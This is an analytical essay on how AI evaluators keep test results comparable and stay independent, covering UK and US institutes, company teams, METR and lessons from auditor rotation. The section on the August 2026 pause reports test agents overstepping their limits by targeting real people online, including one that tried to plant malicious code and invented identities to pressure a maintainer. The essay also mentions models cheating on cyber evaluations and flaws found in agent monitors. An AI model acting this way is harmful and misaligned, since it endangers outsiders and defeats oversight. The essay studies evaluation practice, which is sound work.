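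In early 2026, AISI ran seven models on two custom-built cyber ranges, one of which involved a 32-step attack on a simulated network. In April, it found that Claude Mythos Preview was significantly better than earlier models at multi-step attacks but showed only continued improvement on capture-the-flag tasks. GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one of the simulated attacks from start to finish. The ranges seem to have separated these models better than the shorter capture-the-flag tasks did.

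The first full completion is an unreliable milestone, however, because it depends partly on the number of attempts. The average number of steps completed is better for comparing models because it uses every attempt.

AISI also found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. If newer models cheat more often or more successfully, their scores rise without any improvement in the skill being tested. Staff can correct for this only if they have kept the transcripts. The institute's private question sets are probably the easiest of all its work to compare over time. The cyber tests are closer to a real attack, but their results depend more on tools, budgets and the test environment.

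### The pause in August 2026

In July 2026, the institute was comparing an existing range with a new one by running seven models on them, 122 times in all. A team needs this overlap before it can replace an old test. But on 28 July, staff noticed unusual traffic leaving a test system and stopped the runs. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that agents (models that act on their own over many steps) had targeted real people and organisations over the internet. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the person who had to approve it.

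The institute found such behaviour in 10 of the 122 runs. Nine were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, a faulty prompt had made the task seem impossible within the rules. The same fault could have lowered scores, so the institute would have to separate those runs before using the exercise to link the two ranges.

The incident also shows a danger in keeping procedures stable. AISI had allowed open internet access because it judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough. A new contractor would have had to set up the network afresh and might have questioned the arrangement, or might have copied it.

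The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most testing could resume. Staff had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and changed the design of the tests and their environments.

These changes could move scores in either direction. A model with less internet access may be unable to download a tool it needs, which lowers its score. Monitoring can stop a run that would otherwise have succeeded. Checking that every task has a legitimate solution removes impossible tasks and raises scores. Range results from before and after the redesign are therefore not directly comparable.

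The institute can still compare models by running the old ones in the new environment, without recreating the old, unsafe conditions. It seems well placed to do this. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the July test in simulation, studied Mythos 5 there, and found similar problems in models from other developers. The institute has also scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for earlier incidents, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Rebuilding the test and searching old transcripts would both be much harder for an assessor that had handed over a report and deleted its files.

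The damage to comparability is also limited to the cyber ranges. AISI says all its other evaluations already had finer network controls, so the redesign gives little reason to doubt comparisons of biology or chemistry scores across the summer of 2026.

### Access to new models

A team can't assess a model it doesn't have. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to the UK institute. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, although similar US organisations had access. According to a letter quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, no organisation outside the United States had the model at release.

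The problem looked wider on 25 September, when *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the institute would not get new models from either company. The White House had reportedly asked both to wait until US authorities had tested them. Only a few weeks earlier, the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

On 12 October, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes this as a reversal of the US policy. Narayan named Google's Gemini 4 Argon as one of the models under test. But The Indian Express notes that he did not list them all, so the announcement does not show whether the institute has since received Mythos 5.1.

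Access therefore appears to have returned but not to be secure, because it still depends on voluntary agreements. However, eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that in August Narayan declined to rule out legislation. Asked whether the new arrangement would last, he told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

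Missing one model does limited harm to comparisons between models. If the institute has results for Mythos 5 and later tests Mythos 5.2 in the same way, it can measure the total gain between them, but not how much of it came with Mythos 5.1, unless Anthropic provides that model later. More seriously, the institute could not warn anyone about Mythos 5.1 before its release.

Comparability also depends on the kind of access a company gives evaluators. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI gave AISI non-public tools and details of their safeguards. If a company provided these for one model but only ordinary access for the next, the second model would probably score lower, even if the same staff ran the same tests.

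### Staff, money and publication in London and Washington

When the UK institute's first chair arrived in June 2023, the responsible government department had one AI researcher. By May 2024, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. Two years later it had about 100 employees, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Even if all the early researchers had stayed, they would make up only about a third of the staff, so a permanent team can consist mostly of people who were not there for the first tests.

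Some of its senior people have stayed. Jade Leung was chief technology officer in May 2024 and still held the post in May 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Adam Beaumont was director in December 2025 but no longer held the post by September 2026, when Kelly cites a letter from a different director. Job titles and staff size can't show whether the people who wrote and graded the tests are still there, which matters more for comparing test results.

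The US government's centre has been much less stable. In April 2026, the government hired a director and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been acting director since. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports these changes and other departures. The centre also changed its name during the year to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

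The US centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's, which implies a UK budget of roughly $80 million. The £360 million often quoted for the UK institute is its total backing, so comparing it with the US centre's annual budget would greatly exaggerate the gap. Even the smaller gap affects which tests each can afford to repeat. The laboratory trial with three groups, estimated earlier at $11.6 million, would cost more than the US centre's annual budget but only about a seventh of the UK institute's.

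In August, members of Congress asked why the US centre had stopped publishing its safety reports on particular AI systems. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that in October the centre helped publish advice on managing incidents with AI agents. The Associated Press's statement that the centre has stopped publishing its research is therefore too broad.

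In the same month, the company Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry test it developed with the centre. Its 600 questions cover chemistry that could be used for good or bad purposes. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale ran it on roughly 30 frontier models, which were about 50% accurate overall, and the best model scored about 67%. Scale is keeping the questions private so that models don't learn the answers. DualChem could start a good series, but it can't replace the missing reports on earlier systems. Scale presumably also holds much of the knowledge about how the test works, so the centre could lose that knowledge if the partnership ended.

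When two institutes test a model together, each can keep a record of the results. The British and American institutes jointly assessed versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, and the cyber abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026. If the American institute lost its part of the record, the British one might still have enough material to repeat the comparison.

The UK institute used to publish little about named models. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* counts only two detailed evaluations, alongside results for 22 anonymous models. In 2026, the institute published named findings on Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra. Named findings are more useful for outside comparison than another chart of anonymous models would be, because readers can set them beside the developers' system cards.

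### Teams inside the companies

Most testing still happens inside the companies, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A company's own team has the best access. It can test a model throughout training, remove the safeguards and keep every old version. It can also keep very large records. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* notes that Anthropic searched more than 141,000 past cyber test runs in the summer of 2026 and found three cases in which models had reached real systems.

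An internal team with good access can still lose results to the same interruptions as a public institute. After those incidents, Anthropic briefly paused both its own and outside cyber tests of unreleased models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

Staff changes inside companies are harder to follow. Outsiders may hear about a new head of a risk team but not about the departure of the three people who graded a virology trial. A new leader is more likely to change how the company weighs the evidence, while new graders are more likely to change the scores. OpenAI's written framework can preserve the definition of a threshold when leaders change, but the company's verdicts also rest on a holistic judgement, which is much harder to hand over. If companies published the number of returning staff, as suggested for contractors,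 outsiders could check continuity without anyone being named.

A company can also rewrite its tests and thresholds whenever it likes, as Anthropic did when it changed the definition of CB-2. OpenAI's framework had committed the company to pausing development of a model that reached its Critical threshold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). If a company redefines such a threshold between two models, the second model may avoid a pause that the old definition would have required.

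Public institutes can also rewrite their tests, and sometimes everyone should. In a November 2026 paper, Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests and refusal counts may not show how a model behaves over a longer conversation. If that is right, keeping only the old tests would keep results comparable but miss a real danger. The difficulty inside a company is that the same organisation builds the model, chooses the new test and decides whether to run the old model on it.

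### Non-profits, and which conditions matter most

METR's time-horizon series covers models from several developers, and METR published values from before and after its 2026 revisions. Outsiders can therefore use this public record to follow models across companies, which the companies' own series don't allow. But developers can limit an independent evaluator's access or stop using the evaluator, as the Associated Press points out, so METR's record depends on their cooperation.

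Mythos 5.1 shows how the five conditions depend on one another. The UK institute had money, tests and a growing habit of publishing, but it didn't have the model. Some US organisations had the model. The US government's centre may have been one of them, but it published no reports on particular systems, so outsiders couldn't use any findings it had. Together, the two institutes may have had everything needed for a public comparison, but neither produced one.

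Access and usable tests matter most, because no comparison is possible without them. To be usable, a test needs its old prompts, transcripts and per-task results, along with some way to run the old model. Staff stability comes next. Experienced people grade more consistently and know which results to distrust, but good records can replace part of that knowledge. Funding matters mainly because it pays for the rest, especially reruns and human trials. Outsiders can check a team's record only if the team is free to publish it, though that freedom doesn't improve the record itself.

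On this ranking, standing teams have an advantage over rotating contractors mostly because they are more likely to keep the materials, but contractors can keep them too. Irregular, the security firm that tests models for several developers, traced its customers' separate incidents in 2026 to the same fault in one test scenario. SC Media proposes that every test leave a "receipt" showing which version and settings were used, so that a buyer can check months later whether a newly discovered fault affected its results. A contractor that provides such receipts may keep a better record than a permanent team that does not.

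Nobody appears to have compared standing teams with contractors directly, but it would be simple to do. A developer could give several of each a model that they had all assessed two years earlier, and ask them to reproduce their published scores from their own files. The share of each group whose new scores fell within chance variation of the old ones would measure how well that group had kept what it needed to repeat the test. Those that failed could then work out whether they were missing a prompt, a tool or the person who knew how the test ran.

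## Does a long-serving assessor become less independent?

A team that has assessed every model for years can easily repeat its old tests, but it may be slow to notice that the tests are wrong. Its members get to know the developer's staff and may start to accept explanations that they would once have checked. If the developer pays them, they have a lot to lose from an unwelcome finding. They may also be reluctant to say that a model they cleared last year was dangerous. Because they learned the work together, they may all overlook the same thing. The UK institute, for example, kept allowing open internet access in its cyber tests after models had become able to misuse it.

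Newcomers do find flaws. METR's *Updates* reports that a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Another METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, also a non-profit, got a similar result at OpenAI in the same amount of time. These exercises are only weak evidence for bringing in newcomers, because the companies' own staff might have found the same flaws if they had spent three weeks looking.

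### A consistent series can be wrong

Suppose a team's prompts are weak, so it always gets 15 points less out of a model than a skilled attacker would. The developer's threshold on this test is 60%.

| | Team's score | What an attacker could get |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 40% | 55% |
| Second model | 50% | 65% |
| Third model | 58% | 73% |

The team measures the gains of 10 and 8 points correctly, but it reports all three models as below the threshold when an attacker could get two of them above it. A new team with better prompts might discover this. The main benefit of keeping the same team is therefore more reliable comparisons between models, and the main reason to bring in new assessors is to catch mistakes about whether a model is above the threshold.

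The error may also grow. A team that is good at questioning chatbots may be much worse at getting a model that works alone for hours to show what it can do. If the team's score then falls 25 points short of the model's true ability instead of 15, the team will miss 10 points of real improvement, and the comparison between models will be wrong too.

### Evidence from financial auditing

Financial auditors, the outside accountants who check a company's accounts, face the same pressures, and researchers have studied them for decades. Florio, in *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation*, covers 128 studies from 2000 to 2022 alone. Lawmakers can limit how long a company keeps its audit firm, or how long the same lead partner (the senior accountant in charge) runs the audit:

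| | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
| Longest time with one audit firm | 10 years, which countries may extend | No limit |
| Longest time with one lead partner | 7 years | 5 years |

The EU's limit on audit firms' tenure took effect in 2016 and covers banks, insurers and large listed companies. According to *Auditor Concentration after a Regulatory Experiment*, lawmakers wanted auditors to be more independent and the market to be less concentrated in a few firms. The study notes that the rule could instead increase concentration, because firms with more resources may be better at winning clients that have to change auditors.

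In 2011 the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, raised the idea of limiting how long a firm could audit the same company, as *Mandatory audit firm rotation* recounts. Companies and audit firms objected to the cost, and in 2013 the House of Representatives voted to forbid such a rule. The bill never became law, but the board dropped the idea. Its decision is poor evidence about whether rotation works, since cost and politics both played a part.

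Researchers cannot observe audit quality directly, so they look for signs of it in the accounts. *Audit firm tenure and audit quality*, a study of companies in the S&P Europe 350 share index from 2009 to 2016, uses three sets of signs. One is discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on managers' judgement about when to count income and costs. Unusually large accruals may mean that the auditor let managers make the results look better than they were, or only that the company had an unusual year.

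Carcello and Nagy (2004), in *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, used a more direct measure, comparing US companies that the authorities had cited for fraudulent accounts between 1990 and 2001 with other companies. Fraud was more likely in the first three years with an audit firm, and they found no evidence that it became more likely after a long relationship. But US companies choose when to change auditors, and a company that is hiding something may change for that reason.

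Compulsory changes of auditor largely avoid this problem, because the law sets the date. Italy has required them since 1975. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) reports that new audit firms in Italy worked about 17% more hours than usual in their first year. Even so, the quality of the audited earnings was lower in the first three years than later in the engagement. *The effect of Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation on Audit Quality* (Stix, 2019), a master's thesis on EU companies from 2014 to 2018, found no improvement in audit quality in the first year after a compulsory change. A new auditor knows least about the company in that year, so this result does not rule out a later benefit.

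Changing only the lead partner looks more promising. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, used Chinese records of the corrections that auditors required before companies published their accounts. The audit firms kept their files and methods when partners changed, and they required corrections more often in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The rotation rule fixed the date of the change, so the accounts are unlikely to have got worse in just those two years. More plausibly, the old partners were more careful because a successor would soon see their work, and the new partners noticed things the old ones had missed.

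*Empirical evidence*, a study of Italy, warns against adding such results together. Earlier studies had mostly examined the two kinds of change separately, so they could not show what happens when a country requires both, as Italy has since 2006.

On this evidence, forcing a change of firm has a clear early drawback and an uncertain benefit, while changing the lead partner can improve the work without losing the firm's records. For an AI assessment, this suggests replacing the person who leads the judgement before replacing the organisation that runs the tests.

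### How far the parallel holds

A new auditor checks the accounts against the same accounting standards as the old one, so a company's profits remain roughly comparable from year to year. AI assessors often bring their own tests, so changing firms may also change how risk is measured. Changing firms therefore probably reduces comparability more in AI than in accounting, though this is an inference from how the two kinds of work are organised, not a measured result.

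EU law also eases a change of auditor by requiring the outgoing firm to give its successor access to a handover file. AI assessors have no equally general duty, and much of what they know may be lost when one replaces another. METR contributed to AEF-1, a shared standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluators, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). But two evaluators could follow rules on those subjects and still use different tests.

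Term limits for auditors also do not apply directly to AI assessors. An audit firm that serves ten years checks ten sets of annual accounts, but an assessor working with a developer that releases four models a year would reach ten assessments in two and a half years. The limit should probably be in years if the main worry is friendship with the developer's staff, but the number of models matters more if the worry is that a team will keep missing the same problem.

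The largest difference is that company audits are compulsory and auditors have a legal right to inspect the accounts, while AI assessors mostly work by invitation. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had never meant to claim to have audited anyone, and that expanding such work would depend partly on whether governments required access. An AI assessor can therefore depend on a developer from the first day, even without a long relationship.

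### What the current arrangements say about terms

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators, outside researchers who would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that six companies also pledged at the White House later that month to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The table shows what has happened since and includes two sets of public rules.

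| Arrangement | Work covered | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | None announced |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | Chemical and biological chapter of one risk report | Until the review is done |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in 2027 |
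| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in one large training run | None announced |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Analysis of models' inner workings | None announced |
| White House accord | Safety practices | None announced |
| EU code of practice | Tests before release | No limit |
| Illinois law SB 315 | Compliance, from 2028 | No limit mentioned |

Some of these agreements have an end date, but none has an announced limit on how often a developer may reappoint the same assessor. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the Illinois law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries. Under AB 1405, a bill introduced in California in 2025, AI auditors would instead enrol in a state agency's register. A register does not limit terms, but if it listed each auditor's clients and dates,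 outsiders could see who had served a developer for a long time.

The OpenAI agreements show that a short term does not make an assessor independent. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that OpenAI and Transluce both intend a longer second assessment with broader access. Transluce will write its first report while it still hopes to agree on the second. That does not mean it will soften its findings, but it has more reason to do so under a renewable six-week contract than under a guaranteed five-year contract that nobody can renew or end early. Under the longer contract, the assessor would lose nothing by reporting an unwelcome finding, and the same people could assess several models in a row.

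An assessor's independence can depend more on who controls the work than on how long the contract lasts. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can, in many cases, approve each member of the outside teams and choose which staff they speak to. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

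Other terms protect Apollo better. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how a removal affects its conclusions. An assessor with these protections could be more independent than one without them, whichever has served longer.

Long service can even give an assessor more freedom. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic lets evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications, but reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports five times between October 2025 and November 2026. In October, six METR staff received access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access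 in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings and that METR can publicly dispute any passage Anthropic removes.

SecureBio had already reviewed Anthropic's previous report, but it is still in the lowest of three tiers of access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. If Anthropic had to replace its assessors every few years under these rules, each change could replace an assessor that publishes freely with one that needs its approval. Anthropic will also consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review, which gives SecureBio a reason not to annoy the company. Anthropic could remove both problems by giving every assessor the same publication rights from the start.

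Anthropic compares METR's position to that of the permanent inspectors regulators place in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate. If six people can barely keep up with new documents, they also have little time to question their own earlier work.

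### Who pays, and who gives the orders

The European Commission's code of practice defines independence without mentioning time. It requires outside evaluators to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and to be free from its control in reaching conclusions. It does not specify how much income from one developer makes an evaluator dependent. Earning 80% of income from one developer would presumably fail the test and earning 1% would presumably pass, but the wide range in between is left undefined.

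METR is clearly among the assessors whose independence is at less risk. It says it has not accepted money from AI companies, although it uses their models for free. Donors promised it about $71 million in six months of 2026. But it still depends on the companies for access. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication.

Anthropic named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Faculty's work directly, and that Faculty's parent company, Accenture, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Replacing Faculty's staff every year would not remove this conflict, because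 Accenture would still be in business with Anthropic.

Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund for assessments. Assessors would then not have to rely on fees from the companies they judge. If the fund also chose the assessors, a developer could not drop one for being strict.

According to Reuters, the companies have considered barring evaluators embedded in one company from working in another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it would make each assessor more dependent on one client and prevent the same people from comparing two companies' models.

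A shortage of qualified assessors could make compulsory rotation unworkable. Suppose four developers each need a biology assessor, only five firms are qualified, and no firm may serve two developers at once. A developer that has to change firms then has only one candidate. If that firm declines, the EU's code may let the developer go ahead without outside tests, because it exempts developers that searched early but could not appoint a qualified evaluator.

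Public institutes depend on governments rather than fees. In November 2026, the Associated Press, relying on two unnamed former officials, reported that the White House had asked staff at the US government's testing centre to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that the White House could have findings altered or played down to suit the industry. Others argue that the arrangement could bring the centre more attention and money. The centre had already lost two directors that year, so frequent changes of staff do not guarantee independence.

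The UK institute has a different weakness. Developers give it early access to new models voluntarily, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them, however long its staff's contracts are. The interruption in the autumn lasted 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). A legal right of access would protect the staff's independence more than a term limit would.

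### Keeping the test while changing the people

A developer or institute could keep a permanent core test, run the same way for every model, and change the reviewers who judge what the results mean. The scores would stay comparable, and the reviewers would have no earlier verdict of their own to defend. But new reviewers might accept a bad test because it has a long record. They should therefore have time and money to add their own tasks, which would count towards the verdict but stay out of the long-running series of scores.

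Staggered terms suit the graders better. EU law already requires audit firms to replace their senior staff gradually, person by person. Suppose an AI assessment has six graders and replaces two at each release, and the new graders are 6 points more generous than the old. The average score then rises by 2 points at each of the next three releases, even if the models are no better. That looks like steady progress, whereas replacing all six graders at once would cause a suspicious 6-point jump. But with staggered terms, the four remaining graders and the two new ones can score the same answers at the first change, which would reveal the gap before it affects the series.

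A second team can also repeat a random sample of the work. If a fault affects a share f of the tasks, the chance that a sample of n tasks contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Share of tasks with the fault | Sample needed for a 90% chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 11 tasks |
| 5% | 45 tasks |
| 1% | 230 tasks |

This assumes that the second team recognises the fault whenever it sees it. If it does so only half the time, it needs about twice as many tasks. If it trained with the first team and has the same blind spot, it will miss the fault however many tasks it checks. Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* distinguishes outside assessments that confirm a developer's claims from those that add an independent method. The second team should do both, repeating part of the sample with the original prompts and the rest with its own. In the earlier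 example, only the second team's own prompts would have revealed the missing 15 points.

The remaining design gives the test to a custodian, who stores the questions, transcripts and old results but does not decide whether a model is safe. According to MINT Lab, the US non-profit AVERI has tried part of this with Google, which could not see the evaluator's test prompts. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a government version, in which the US standards institute evaluates models on data their developers have not seen. A custodian keeps the series going when assessors change, and a developer or government gains less by pressuring someone who gives no verdict. But the custodian could become attached to an outdated test, so the assessors need the right to demand a replacement and a period when both tests are run.

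These designs work best together. For biology and cybersecurity, where few people have both the skills and the security clearance, a public institute could hold the core test and replace a third of its graders at a time. An outside lead reviewer could serve a single term of about five years, like a US audit partner, and a second team could repeat a sample of the assessment at every major release. The lead reviewer would see enough models to judge how they had changed, and would finish the term knowing that a successor would soon read the files.
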